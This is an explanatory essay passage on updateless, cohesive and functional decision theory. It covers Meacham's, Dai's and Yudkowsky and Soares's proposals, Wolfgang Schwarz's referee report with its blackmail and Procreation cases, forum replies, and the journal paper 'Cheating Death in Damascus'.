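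In a 2004 paper, Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne showed that people who do maximise expected utility can get into similar trouble. In their example, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them all to Eve within two minutes. Each piece is worth its own size to her, so the whole apple is worth 1. If she takes infinitely many pieces, she will be expelled from Eden, which is worth −10 to her. Taking one more piece never turns a finite number of pieces into an infinite one, so taking a piece is always slightly better than declining it. Eve therefore takes every piece and ends up with −9, although she could have had 0 by taking none.

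She would have been fine if she could have bound herself at the start to take, say, the first hundred pieces and no more. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne concluded that certain situations exploit rational agents who cannot bind themselves, and that this is not the fault of decision theory.

### Cohesive decision theory

Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, rejected this defence. Some philosophers had defended CDT in a similar way, by pointing out that its problems in certain cases disappear if the agent can choose at random. In Meacham's view, both defences show only that the agent would do well in a situation where she had more options. That would excuse a decision theory if no theory could do better without the extra options. To show that a theory could, Meacham constructed one under which agents act as they would earlier have bound themselves to act.

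He called it cohesive decision theory. The agent considers "comprehensive strategies", each of which picks out an act for every decision she could ever face. She scores each strategy CS by

CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(w : CS) × iu(w)

where *w* ranges over the ways the world could be, iu(w) is the value she initially gave to *w*, and ic(w : CS) is how likely her initial beliefs make *w* if she follows the strategy. She then does whatever the best strategy prescribes for the decision in front of her. The expression ic(w : CS) can stand for an ordinary conditional probability, which gives an evidential version of the theory, or for the probability that *w* would come about if she followed the strategy, which gives a causal version.

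One of Meacham's examples, which he takes from Arntzenius, shows how the evidential version differs from ordinary EDT. The Yankees and the Red Sox are about to play ten games, and the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each one. You must bet on every game, at these odds:

| | Yankees win | Red Sox win |
|---|---|---|
| You bet on the Yankees | +$1 | −$2 |
| You bet on the Red Sox | −$1 | +$2 |

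A bet on the Yankees has an expected value of 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = $0.70, and a bet on the Red Sox has an expected value of −$0.70. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells an EDT agent whether she will win it. If the predictor says she will win, she bets on the Red Sox, because a winning bet on them pays $2 and a winning bet on the Yankees pays only $1. If the predictor says she will lose, she again bets on the Red Sox, because a losing bet on them loses $1 instead of $2. She therefore bets on the Red Sox in every game and can expect to lose $7 over the series.

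The cohesive agent compares strategies using the beliefs she had before the predictor spoke. Always betting on the Yankees is worth $7 and always betting on the Red Sox is worth −$7, so she bets on the Yankees whatever the predictor says. If she hears that she is about to lose, she still makes that bet and is sure to lose $2, although betting on the Red Sox would have lost her only $1. Someone who pays Omega on tails makes the same kind of sacrifice.

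Meacham used the theory mainly as a counterexample to the claim that every theory leads to disaster for agents who cannot bind themselves. He discussed its merits mostly in a long footnote, number 34, where he pointed out that it requires no willpower, foresight or earlier commitment. He also made the point that Dai made with the urn, that the agent's evidence still guides her acts because a strategy can prescribe different acts for different beliefs.

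In the footnote, Meacham also answered a complaint from several people, who asked why an agent should do what looks reasonable on her initial beliefs rather than her current ones. He replied that if "reasonable" means maximising expected utility on current beliefs, then to make the complaint is to assume the theory he is questioning. He thought a theory should be judged by whether its recommendations seem right, and conceded that some of his own theory's recommendations do not. For example, an alcoholic might enjoy the atmosphere at the local bar but expect to start drinking if she goes. Cohesive decision theory recommends that she go, because the strategy of going and not drinking scores best.

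It is also unclear which beliefs count as initial. Meacham thought it arbitrary to use the first beliefs a person happened to have, and preferred the beliefs she ought to have if she had no evidence. At the end of the footnote he sketched a version for many agents, in which each follows her strategy from the best assignment of strategies to all possible agents.

### How closely they match

The table sets UDT, in its 2010 form, beside its two closest counterparts.

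| | UDT | Cohesive decision theory | Resolute choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent compares | Mappings from inputs to outputs | Strategies for every possible decision | Plans for a series of choices |
| How she ranks them | Expected utility on her starting beliefs | Expected utility on her initial beliefs | Her preferences at the outset, which need not follow expected utility |
| Does she need an earlier plan? | No | No | Yes |
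| What she takes to vary with her choice | Every computation logically tied to hers | What following the strategy would cause, or what it indicates | Left open |
| Does she pay Omega on tails? | Yes | Evidential version: yes. Causal version: only if her strategy can affect the prediction | Only if she had planned to |

Cohesive decision theory is closer to updateless decision theory than resolute choice is. Resolute choice is more permissive, because it requires the agent to stand by her plan but puts few limits on which plan she should adopt. Meacham adds that both McClennen and Gauthier rely on the agent having committed herself earlier, and Nesov designed his case so that she has had no chance to do so.

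The main thing missing from Meacham's theory is Dai's idea that an agent chooses for every instance of the computation it is running. This matters when the prediction is very old. Meacham observes that a CDT agent who could bind herself would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem if the prediction was made before she was born, because nothing she does can affect it. For the same reason, a causal cohesive agent would refuse to pay Omega if Omega's prediction were that old. A UDT agent pays however old the prediction is, because the prediction depends on the output of the agent's computation.

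The evidential cohesive agent also pays, because following a strategy is evidence that the predictor foresaw it. But she counts any correlation with her strategy, including one that comes from a gene or a lesion, whereas Dai's agent counts only what depends logically on its output. Meacham's many-agent version is the closest to Dai's, but it links the agents through a shared set of initial beliefs, and he says nothing about whether they run the same computation.

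### Dai asks why philosophers were not interested

The dates make borrowing in either direction unlikely. *Philosophical Studies* received Meacham's paper in 2008 and published it in 2010, while Nesov posted in March 2009 and Dai in August 2009. Meacham cites only philosophers and other academic decision theorists, and Dai built on forum discussions. Within about a month of posting, Dai came across a 1997 academic paper that contained a similar idea, though its authors did not like the idea.

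In early 2024, Dai wrote on LessWrong that he found it curious that none of his ideas had a following in academia or been reinvented there. He gave UDT as one example and wondered how big academia's blind spots were. The decision theorist Sylvester Kollin replied that UDT was not rigorous enough and that nobody had published a paper on it. Kollin quoted the philosopher Hilary Greaves, who had said on a podcast that the literature on theories like TDT, UDT and FDT lacked the precision of the work on CDT and EDT. Greaves was not sure whether they were a real competitor or only "some intriguing ideas" that might one day lead to one.

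Kollin also questioned whether UDT was new, and named resolute choice and cohesive decision theory as apparent counterparts. Kollin reads the causal and evidential versions of Meacham's cohesive decision theory as CDT and EDT without updating. Kollin also pointed to work by Wolfgang Spohn, Justin Fisher and Roland Poellinger for the idea of choosing the output of a computation. Another commenter suggested that forum members ask themselves why they did not know of these counterparts, since resolute choice even appears in a standard introductory article.

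Dai thought he had seen Meacham's and Spohn's papers before and forgotten them, and he agreed that cohesive decision theory seemed equivalent to CDT or EDT without updating. But he maintained that nobody in academia had combined updatelessness with the idea of choosing as a computation, at least until MIRI's "Cheating Death in Damascus". Its authors had searched the literature, he said, and would have told him if they had found a close match. He also accepted the criticism about rigour, and said that he and others had been unable to find an exact formulation without serious open problems. He said he had not written the missing paper because he disliked writing for academic journals.

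Both seem largely right. Philosophers had worked out the updateless half of the theory, and Meacham stated it more exactly than Dai did. Nobody in the exchange produced an academic work that combined it with the logical half. But philosophers would have needed a reason to want the combination, so the lack of such a work does not show that they overlooked something. Kollin asked what was so special about the combination and had not seen a good case for paying Omega.

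Dai was also unsure whether he would pay, but he was more confident that we should build AIs that do. Kollin replied that forum discussions often conflate the questions of whether an updateless policy is rational, whether we should build agents that follow one, and whether advanced agents will adopt one. A philosopher who cares only about the first question could reasonably find UDT less exciting than an AI designer does.

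There has been some progress on both complaints. Armstrong, in his Oxford report, called his theory the anthropic version of UDT, so the idea has appeared in at least a little university research. On rigour, *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketched results for several versions of UDT about when an agent would keep its properties over time.

### The trouble with starting beliefs

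UDT and cohesive decision theory share a weakness, which is that everything depends on the agent's initial beliefs. A reader of Nesov's post illustrated this with "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. If you have a probability *n* of meeting No-mega and otherwise play Omega's game, paying is worth (1 − *n*) × $4,950 and refusing is worth *n* × $10,000, so paying is better only if *n* is below about 0.33. An updateless agent keeps the original *n* in the calculation even after it meets Omega, when worrying about No-mega may seem pointless. One participant thought it obviously wrong to go on using old probabilities, a complaint Meacham also kept hearing about his theory.

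Philosophers found the objection separately. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz groups cohesive decision theory with FDT and Fisher's disposition-based theory. He raises a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge, in which a demon puts a million dollars in the opaque box only if you would have taken both boxes in the original Newcomb's problem. Everyone sensibly takes both boxes from the demon, but habitual one-boxers leave with $1,000 and habitual two-boxers with $1,001,000. Schwarz sees no reason to think we are more likely to meet Newcomb's predictor than the demon.

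This is a good reply to anyone who claims that one-boxers do better in general. It is a weaker objection to UDT and cohesive decision theory, because under both theories an agent who thought the demon more likely should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. But their advice still depends on the probability of meetings that will probably never happen, and neither theory includes an account of where that probability should come from.

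In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (September 2023), Dai himself listed seven open problems and said he was not sure that UDT was even on the right track. One problem is that people seem to have "indexical" values, meaning that they care about themselves in particular. UDT assigns value to whole ways the world might run, which leaves no room for special concern for yourself. After the coin lands tails, for example, you may want money for yourself in the world you are actually in, but UDT implicitly assumes that you have no such preference.

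In another problem, a population consists mostly of UDT agents, with a few CDT agents. They meet in random pairs to play a Prisoner's Dilemma, and nobody knows who is who. The UDT agents cooperate because their partner is probably like them. With the payoffs used for Gauthier's argument and 5% CDT agents, a UDT agent averages 0.95 × 2 = 1.9, while a CDT agent averages 0.95 × 3 + 0.05 × 1 = 2.9. A CDT agent in that population would not want to convert. Dai asked what this implies, since a CDT agent's willingness to rewrite itself had been one of the main arguments against CDT.

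The most careful recent defence is Demski's *Coherent Care* (2026). Demski argues that a decision problem is a test of how well a way of deciding does. He therefore rejects the common attempt to reconcile the theories by saying that UDT evaluates policies while CDT and EDT evaluate acts, so that they answer different questions. The agent may have to decide several times in one problem, including inside a predictor's simulation, and her beliefs must match what actually happens to agents who decide as she does. The smoking lesion fails this requirement for CDT agents, because they would all smoke and the statistics could not be true of them. Counterfactual mugging meets it, and agents who pay do better in it on average.

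Much depends on how exactly the beliefs must match. Demski considers a stricter requirement, under which an agent inside Omega's simulation must know that she might be simulated. An ordinary updating agent would then have her own reason to pay, because her answer might be the one that earns the $10,000. Demski prefers the looser requirement, which covers more problems and favours UDT, but could imagine deciding that the two are equally general.

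Demski also admits that UDT gives the best policy for any problem that meets the looser requirement only if the agent already has the right starting probabilities, which the problem does not supply. CDT and EDT need only the agent's current beliefs. It is unclear, for example, which mathematical truths the starting beliefs should include. According to LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, UDT works well when the agent gave the problem a high probability from the start, but in some senses a UDT agent does not learn. The post describes an approach that lets the agent change some of the probabilities without updating fully on the evidence. Demski is also working on an account in which an agent may refuse to pay Omega if she cares about the real world in particular and treats how the coin landed as part of what she should care about.

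## Functional decision theory before a journal referee

Dai never wrote UDT up for a journal. Yudkowsky and Soares submitted a paper on FDT to a journal, but the editors rejected it. Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed the paper, posted his report on his blog. In it, he separated his reasons for thinking the theory false from his reasons for opposing publication of the paper as it stood.

### A rule for choosing outputs

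FDT joins TDT's main idea, that the agent chooses the output of the computation she is running, to UDT's treatment of evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares write FDT and its two rivals in the same form. Under each theory, the agent picks the act *a* that makes a certain quantity as large as possible:

EDT: E(V | Obs = x, Act = a)

CDT: E(V | Obs = x, do(Act = a))

FDT: E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

E(V | …) is the expected value of the outcome given whatever follows the bar. *P* is the agent's probabilities, *G* is a graph of what depends on what, and *x* is what the agent has observed. "Do" is Pearl's operation of setting a variable directly. FDT(P, G, x) is a variable in the agent's model of the world that stands for the result of running FDT on her beliefs and observations. She can have a variable for this result without knowing its value, just as you can write down "678 × 987" before working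 it out.

The CDT agent sets her physical act, so only the effects of the act change, whereas the FDT agent sets the output of her decision function, so everything that depends on that output changes, including an accurate prediction of it. The CDT agent also conditions on her observation *x*, which rules out every possibility that conflicts with it. The FDT agent uses *x* only to pick which variable to set, much as Dai's agent uses its input to identify the question it is answering. Yudkowsky and Soares add that they would prefer the agent to choose a whole policy, as UDT agents have done since 2010, but the simpler rule gives the same answers in their examples.

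They call the relation the graph has to capture "subjunctive dependence". When two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both subjunctively depends on that function. Like Yudkowsky in 2010, they illustrate this with two distant calculators working out the same sum, here 6288 + 1048. The displays will agree although neither calculator affects the other. But if a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo are both pink, that is mere correlation, since buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the one in Tokyo. Ordinary causal dependence is a special case, as when a scribe copies the Paris calculator's display and would have written something else if the display had been different.

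A predictor with a good model of you is like the second calculator. An imperfect model weakens the dependence but does not remove it. The smoking lesion does not work out what you will decide, so it is like the pink casing.

The formula works only if someone supplies a graph that shows the subjunctive dependences. Pearl had shown how to discover causal structure from observation and experiment, but Yudkowsky and Soares had no such method for subjunctive dependence, and they call this perhaps the theory's largest open problem.

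### Twins, a hitchhiker and two transparent boxes

In their version of the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent and her perfect psychological twin choose in separate rooms. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. A CDT agent defects, as in the case of the two identical programs. An FDT agent treats both choices as outputs of one function. Setting the output to "cooperate" gives her $1,000,000 and setting it to "defect" gives her $1,000, so she cooperates.

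An EDT agent also cooperates here, so the case does not show what is new about FDT. To show that, Yudkowsky and Soares use Parfit's hitchhiker, which they take from the philosopher Derek Parfit. You are dying in the desert. A driver offers to take you to the city if you agree to withdraw $1,000 there and give it to her. She cannot make you pay once you arrive, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. Dying would be as bad for you as losing $1,000,000.

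Suppose you have reached the city. A CDT agent sees that paying gains her nothing. An EDT agent already knows that she is safe, so learning that she had paid would only be bad news. Both could have foreseen this in the desert, so neither could honestly promise to pay, and the driver would probably have left them there. An FDT agent in the city still counts the desert among the things that depend on her output. If the driver is right 99% of the time about honest and dishonest passengers alike, the sums are:

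Pay: 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990

Refuse: 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) + 0.01 × $0 = −$990,000

She pays, although she can see that she is no longer in any danger.

Many people would pay the driver too, and Yudkowsky and Soares use this to argue for a much less popular choice. In Gary Drescher's version of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills box B only if she predicts that you would take only that box on seeing both full. When both are full, most people think you should take both, and CDT and EDT agents do. With a 99% reliable predictor, an FDT agent values taking only box B at about $990,000 and taking both at about $11,000, so she leaves behind the $1,000 she can see in the other box. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this problem has the same structure as the driver case, since in both a large benefit goes only to people who would afterwards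 give up $1,000. They suggest that we judge the cases differently because we picture a death in one and money in the other, or because cheating the driver seems immoral.

| | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Take both | Take one | Take one |
| Smoking lesion (EDT without the tickle defence) | Smoke | Refrain | Smoke |
| Twin Prisoner's Dilemma | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |
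| Parfit's hitchhiker, in the city | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |
| Transparent boxes, both full | Take both | Take both | Take one |

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a correct decision theory should approve of its own use. A CDT agent who expects to meet predictors would want to stop using CDT, and they know of no fair problem in which an FDT agent would want to stop using FDT. A later forum post, *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games*, applies this test to FDT in a game between twins, one a guard and the other an inmate. It argues that an agent who knew such a game was coming would not want to play it as an FDT agent does.

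### What the theory borrows

Yudkowsky and Soares name six works with ideas like theirs. Three are by the philosophers Spohn, Meacham and Gauthier. The others are Yudkowsky's own paper on TDT, Dai's post on UDT and Drescher's 2006 book *Good and Real*. They also borrow Pearl's graphs and take a general formula for expected utility from Gibbard and Harper. They claim one contribution of their own, a single rule that gives all these verdicts without adjustments for each new case.

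The main result that Yudkowsky and Soares borrow from academic decision theory is Joyce's representation theorem, which covers both EDT and CDT because it leaves open how the agent should suppose that she performs an act. They argue that it covers FDT for the same reason. They describe FDT as "a cousin of CDT" that puts different limits on what the agent imagines when she imagines acting otherwise.

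### What the referee wanted changed

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz says he advised the journal to accept a resubmission with major revisions. The editors rejected the paper because it still had serious problems after one revision, and he thought their decision understandable. He denies that they rejected it because the authors were outsiders, and notes that highly ranked philosophy journals accept fewer than 5% of submissions.

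He judged the paper by four standards: it should make a significant point, be clear, correctly describe its relation to the existing literature, and support its main claims with coherent arguments. He thought it met only the first. He did not treat being unconvinced as a reason to reject it, because published papers rarely convince him either.

Schwarz's longest complaint is that the paper is inconsistent about what the agent should suppose. In parts of it, she supposes that FDT gives a certain output. In much of the rest, she seems to suppose that she performs a certain act, as she would under CDT, and the authors merely disagree with causal decision theorists about what would happen if she did. If that is their view, Schwarz says, FDT is a special case of CDT as Stalnaker, Gibbard and Harper, and Joyce understand it, and the authors need to argue for their claims about what would happen.

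He thinks that argument would be hard to give. Suppose the boxes are transparent and the right-hand one is empty. What would happen if you took only that box? The natural answer is that you would get an empty box, and how well one-boxers do in the long run is irrelevant to this. Schwarz grants that if the predictor is highly reliable, the question can also be read so that the answer is a million dollars, as Terry Horgan has argued. But the first reading is still available, and it is the more obvious one when the predictor is less reliable.

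The problem is worse in blackmail cases. An FDT agent refuses to pay because, if FDT outputs refusal, the blackmailer will probably leave her alone. She therefore judges refusal mostly by situations in which nobody blackmails her and she has nothing to refuse, so these can't be the situations she would be in if she refused. Schwarz recommended dropping all claims about what would happen if the agent acted differently, and defining an act's value only by supposing that FDT outputs it.

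This complaint still applies to the version of the paper now online. Yudkowsky and Soares introduce expected utility with a formula about scenarios in which the agent executes an act, and they later say that box B would have been full if their CDT agent had taken one box. The formula for FDT does what Schwarz asked for, so he was mostly asking them to follow their own definition.

The word "subjunctive" adds to the confusion because causal decision theorists were already using it. For them, to suppose something subjunctively is to ask what would be the case if it were true, not what you would believe if you learned it. In a post on the philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel, Schwarz gives Sobel's account as one exact version, on which "if A were done, B would be the case" is true if B is the case and would remain so, or if B is not the case but doing A would cause it. In *Absolution of a Causal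 Decision Theorist*, Fusco uses the term "subjunctive-suppositional" when discussing how a follower of CDT must reason.

In this older sense, the contents of box B do not depend subjunctively on your choice, because an empty box would stay empty whatever you chose. In the sense that Yudkowsky and Soares define, the contents and your choice both depend subjunctively on the same function. A philosopher who skips the definition will think Yudkowsky and Soares have made an elementary mistake about the box. Schwarz remarks in his report that causal decision theorists agree with defenders of FDT that subjunctive dependence is relevant, but the two sides mean different things by the phrase.

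### Joyce's theorem and the missing predecessors

Schwarz doubted that Joyce's theorem carries over to FDT. The theorem requires that when an agent supposes an act, her probabilities stay coherent and she treats the act as certain. FDT seems to violate both conditions. Supposing that a function gives an output it does not give means supposing a mathematical falsehood, which Schwarz thought would probably make her probabilities incoherent. And if she supposes that the output is to refuse a blackmailer, she should think it unlikely that she will ever have one to refuse, so she does not treat refusing as certain.

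Yudkowsky and Soares could probably answer the point about certainty with the version of FDT they say they prefer, in which the agent chooses policies. An agent can have a policy of refusing blackmailers even if none ever writes to her, so she can treat the policy as certain when she supposes it. This doesn't answer the point about coherence, and until someone does, FDT lacks the foundation that Yudkowsky and Soares claimed for it.

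Schwarz also complained that the paper did not mention two close predecessors, Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* and Justin Fisher's *Disposition-Based Decision Theory*. Fisher identified problems in Gauthier's way of judging acts by the dispositions behind them, repaired it and compared the result with CDT. On Fisher's version, you look back to a "critical point", the last natural opportunity to shape your dispositions before the choice, and ask which disposition would have been best to have from then on. In Newcomb's problem this point comes before the predictor studies you, so the theory recommends taking one box. Fisher thought that appeals to intuition could not settle whether this theory or CDT was better. In the paper's abstract, he defended his theory on the ground that it better serves the purposes for which people actually use the notion of rationality.

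The online paper does cite Gauthier's 1994 article "Assure and Threaten", but only in the list of six. The manuscript that Schwarz refereed may have lacked the list, or he may have meant that the authors ignored the theory in Gauthier's book *Morals by Agreement*. The online paper does not discuss that book or cite Fisher.

LessWrong had discussed Fisher's theory years earlier, while its members were still debating TDT. One member said the two theories were very similar, and Yudkowsky replied that Fisher's came close to TDT but fell short of it. He argued that if the predictor studied the universe a billion years ago, you could not have shaped your dispositions early enough to affect the prediction, so a follower of Fisher's theory might take both boxes. The member answered that Fisher places the critical point before anyone fills the box. Yudkowsky also objected that Fisher needs some other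 decision theory to pick the best disposition, whereas a TDT agent simply chooses well at the time. Schwarz wanted to see these comparisons, and a page of them would have met much of his complaint.

### What the paper said about EDT and CDT

Schwarz thought the criticisms of the rival theories were mostly unoriginal, superficial or mistaken. Besides the medical cases, he objected to the claim that an EDT agent who is certain she will perform an act must perform it. The reasoning seems to be that the alternatives are excluded because their expected values are undefined, as with the $5 and $10 bills. Schwarz replied that many people have argued that such values can be defined, and that he could not see why an act with any defined value should be preferred to one whose value is undefined.

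The online version states the assumption explicitly, as a rule that the agent does not consider acts with probability zero. It also gives a case in which the agent is not completely certain what she will do. She can take $1 or $100, and there is a minute chance that a cosmic ray will make her do the opposite of what she otherwise would, in which case she must pay $1,000 for a check-up. If she almost always takes the $1, then taking the $100 is strong evidence of a cosmic ray. EDT therefore values taking the $100 at about $100 − $1,000 = −$900, so she takes the $1. This case avoids Schwarz's point about undefined values, but only for an agent who starts out nearly certain that she will take the $1.

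Schwarz also rejected the claim that a CDT agent imagines something impossible, namely her body doing one thing while her decision function outputs another. When he asks what would happen if you took one box, he imagines that your decision function outputs one-boxing. He complained that the paper discussed only Pearl's account of CDT, which he found sketchier than those of Lewis, Joyce and Skyrms. He added that even on Pearl's account, the agent need not imagine anything impossible.

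### A dollar for a blackmailer

Schwarz argues against FDT mainly through examples. In the best known, you have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and a blackmailer will keep quiet if you pay her $1, once. She is extremely good at predicting who will pay, but not infallible. You are certain you will never be in a situation like this again, so refusing would not deter anyone. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay. An FDT agent refuses, because people who would refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz does not see why that should matter to someone who is already being blackmailed.

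How reliable the blackmailer must be depends on the stakes. Yudkowsky and Soares work through a similar case, in which the blackmailer demands $1,000 and exposure would cost the victim $1,000,000. If people who would pay always get a demand, and people who would refuse get one by mistake with probability *e*, the sums for an FDT agent are:

Pay: −$1,000

Refuse: −*e* × $1,000,000

She refuses if *e* is below 0.1%. At 0.09%, refusing costs her $900 on average. At 0.11% (the paper prints 0.011%, which must be a slip), refusing costs $1,100, so she pays. If the demand is $1 and the harm is the same, she refuses only if the blackmailer approaches fewer than one refuser in a million.

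In 2022 a commenter on Schwarz's blog called it a major mistake to say that FDT agents refuse to pay even when the blackmailer is fallible and demands only $1. Schwarz answered that there is still a possible case in which an FDT agent refuses to pay $1 to a highly but not perfectly reliable blackmailer. He is right, and his example needs only one such case, although the blackmailer has to be far more reliable than any real one.

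In such a case, an FDT agent who holds the letter knows that the blackmailer has misjudged her and that she can avoid ruin for $1, yet she still chooses ruin. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this choice because the kind of agent who refuses does better. Schwarz admits that his example is not much of an objection to people who accept this choice, since neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises. He also questions whether FDT agents do better overall, which depends on how you measure success.

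### A father who used the same theory

His other case, Procreation, is meant to show that FDT goes further than rewarding people for their own dispositions. You are deciding whether to have children. You know that having them would make you miserable, but you would rather exist miserably than not exist. You also have reason to believe that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT.

Suppose a happy life is worth 100 to you, a miserable one 40, and never existing 0. You are 90% confident about your father, and if you are wrong about him you would have existed anyway. An FDT agent considers what follows from each output of FDT, for her father as well as for herself:

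Have children: 40

Do not have children: 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 100 = 10

So the FDT agent has children and is miserable. A CDT agent notices that she already exists and that nothing she does can change that. She values having no children at 100 and having them at 40, so she has none and is happy.

In the blackmail case, you can at least say that the agent's willingness to refuse protected her from other blackmailers. In Procreation, her own willingness to have children did nothing to bring her into existence, because her father chose before she had any dispositions. Schwarz wrote that he could not see even a statistical sense in which FDT agents do better in this case.

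One of the two main replies from commenters on his blog was that the case compares the theories unfairly. The CDT agent chooses between a happy life and a miserable one, while the FDT agent, because her father used the same theory, chooses between a miserable life and none. To make the comparison even, a variant discussed on LessWrong gives each agent a father who followed her own theory. The CDT agent's father would then have had no children, so she would probably not exist, while the FDT agent would exist and be miserable. The dispute continued over several posts. In *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, a critic of FDT answered that if someone rigs the world against rational people, being rational will sometimes leave them worse off.

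The variant shows that sharing a decision theory with your father can help you. But this does not help the FDT agent in the original case, because she already exists and would be happier without children, regardless of what she imagines about her father.

The other reply was that the story makes no sense. The father's existence did not depend on his choice the way yours depends on your choice, so an FDT agent in his position would have had no children. To make the choices match, his own father must have faced the same choice, and so on without end. Schwarz answered that he had said only that you have reason to believe your father faced the same choice, and that he would accept correction from anyone who properly applied FDT to the case. The story does have a gap, since it is hard to see what could give you such a reason. But people can have good evidence for something false, and a decision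 theory should apply to them too.

### Are you the person or the prediction?

Members of the LessWrong forum discussed the report in January 2019 in a thread titled *On Functional Decision Theory (Wolfgang Schwarz)*. The first reply was that the blackmail case is logically inconsistent, because nobody would blackmail an FDT agent. Another member answered that people do stupid things all the time, and that Yudkowsky and Soares say an FDT agent should refuse an imperfect blackmailer. Schwarz has said that all his cases involve fallible predictors, so the charge of inconsistency does not apply to them.

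A member called dxu gave a more interesting answer, which forum members came to regard highly. According to dxu, Schwarz wrongly assumes that how you got into a situation is irrelevant to what you should do in it. Suppose Omega predicts how you would do in a chess game against Garry Kasparov and gives you $500 if it predicts that you would win. Nobody plays the game, but whether you get the $500 depends on how it would go. Someone could also tell the story from the point of view of the player in the game, who would not know that it was hypothetical. In the same way, the "you" with the blackmail letter might be the real person or only the person the blackmailer imagined when she was deciding whether to write. If you pay, you are almost certainly real, but if you refuse, you are very likely the imagined person, and your refusal has protected the real one.

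Another participant asked what this means if taken literally. It might mean that predicting someone creates a conscious simulation, so you can't tell whether you are the simulation. That seems implausible for a blackmailer who just notices that you look nervous. It would also give CDT agents a reason to refuse, since a simulated agent who refuses causes the real one to escape the blackmail. Or it might mean that you should doubt whether you exist, which is hard to do while you are thinking about it. The participant added that philosophers could hardly be blamed for missing these ideas, since the paper argues for neither.

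Schwarz replied in his comments in May 2020. He agreed that he makes the assumption, and noted that dxu had conceded it is intuitively plausible. He found no argument against it in the paper or in dxu's comment. He was sure that he was the real version of himself, and that nothing he could do would make him merely hypothetical.

 

Schwarz has the stronger argument here, because dxu explained how an FDT agent sees the situation but gave no reason to see it that way. It was also unfair of dxu to call philosophers nearly incapable of recognising the assumption, since Gauthier, McClennen and Meacham had all questioned it in print.

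### Changing what the agent wants

Schwarz accepts that agents who refuse blackmailers and cooperate with their twins have an advantage, and that this needs explaining. His explanation is that a CDT agent who cared about different things would behave the same way. In his version of the twin case, two prisoners serve one year each if both stay silent and five years each if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten years. Suppose one prisoner cares as much about her twin's sentence as about her own. If the twin stays silent, the two serve two years in total if she stays silent too and ten if she confesses. If the twin confesses, the total is ten either way. Silence is never worse and sometimes better, so a CDT agent with these values stays silent. Similarly, a CDT agent proud enough to prefer ruin to submission will refuse a blackmailer.

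The commenter who had objected to the $1 case replied that this abandons the distinction between goals and strategies. The commenter compared each thought experiment to a software test, which you do not pass by changing what counts as passing. This reply is fair if the question is what a selfish agent should do, but Schwarz was explaining why evolution or an engineer might produce agents who cooperate. In the comments on his later post about binding, Schwarz wondered how much of the case for FDT depends on treating people as if they cared only about money, pleasure or years in prison, when they also care about integrity, reputation and punishing unfair offers.

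Another commenter, who signed as D, thought that the million dollars makes one-boxing sound wiser than it is, and proposed a more ordinary case. As Schwarz restated it, Alice pays Fred $20 on Monday and asks for $9 back on Friday. She would have paid him $10, but she worked out that FDT recommends returning the $9 and found this amusing, so she paid $20. Fred can keep the $20 by refusing, but if he follows FDT, he compares $20 − $9 = $11 with $10 and hands over the $9. Yudkowsky and Soares had changed the story to make one-boxing look sensible, and D's change makes it look less sensible. Both changes support Yudkowsky and Soares's point that intuitions about these cases depend on the framing, which weakens their own appeal to intuition as well as Schwarz's.

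In 2022 D returned with a case that is a problem for CDT. In Schwarz's version, three pilots with the same data decide by majority vote whether to continue a flight or divert. Each pilot's vote matters only if the other two disagree, and a disagreement suggests that something has gone wrong, in which case diverting is best. So CDT seems to recommend that each pilot vote to divert, and they abandon a perfectly good flight. EDT recommends voting to continue, which is intuitively right. Schwarz called the result perplexing at first glance and noted that this Newcomb-like problem would be fairly easy to set up in real life.

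D suspected that FDT would do even worse in the original version, where three identical autopilots have to adjust the controls many times a second. An autopilot following FDT would suppose that its function had also given different commands in the past, which would conflict with its instrument readings of the plane's current position. Schwarz understood the worry but wanted a simple example to confirm it.

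## "Cheating Death in Damascus" in the Journal of Philosophy

A different paper on FDT, *Cheating Death in Damascus*, did pass peer review at a leading philosophy journal. Soares wrote it with Benjamin Levinstein, a decision theorist at Rutgers University and the University of Illinois. The first version (Soares and Levinstein 2017) set out the theory for the Formal Epistemology Workshop in Seattle in May 2017. The *Journal of Philosophy* had accepted a revised version by November 2019 and published it in May 2020 under the same title, with Levinstein's name first (Levinstein and Soares 2020).

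### What changed on the way

"Cheating Death in Damascus" argues for less than MIRI's own researchers believed. MIRI's 2017 announcement, *New paper*, described FDT as an umbrella theory that makes fewer philosophical commitments than UDT and is easier to explain. MIRI's researchers tended to hold further views about updatelessness and about probabilities for logical facts, which they knew were further from the mainstream. Levinstein and Soares leave out the transparent Newcomb problem and Parfit's hitchhiker, in which Yudkowsky and Soares say the agent should give up money after she has seen how things turned out. A footnote says that Levinstein and Soares favour a version of FDT that differs in a few more important ways. In the workshop version, the same footnote cites Dai's 2009 post.

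The journal version of *Cheating Death in Damascus* also relies less on Newcomb's problem. Levinstein and Soares grant that intuitions about it are too divided to settle anything, and look for cases where they expect nearly everyone to agree. They also discuss CDT more fully, as Schwarz had asked. They begin with Lewis's dependency hypotheses, use Pearl's graphs for convenience, and respond to recent work by Joyce and by Frank Arntzenius. They do not repeat the claim that Joyce's representation theorem covers FDT.

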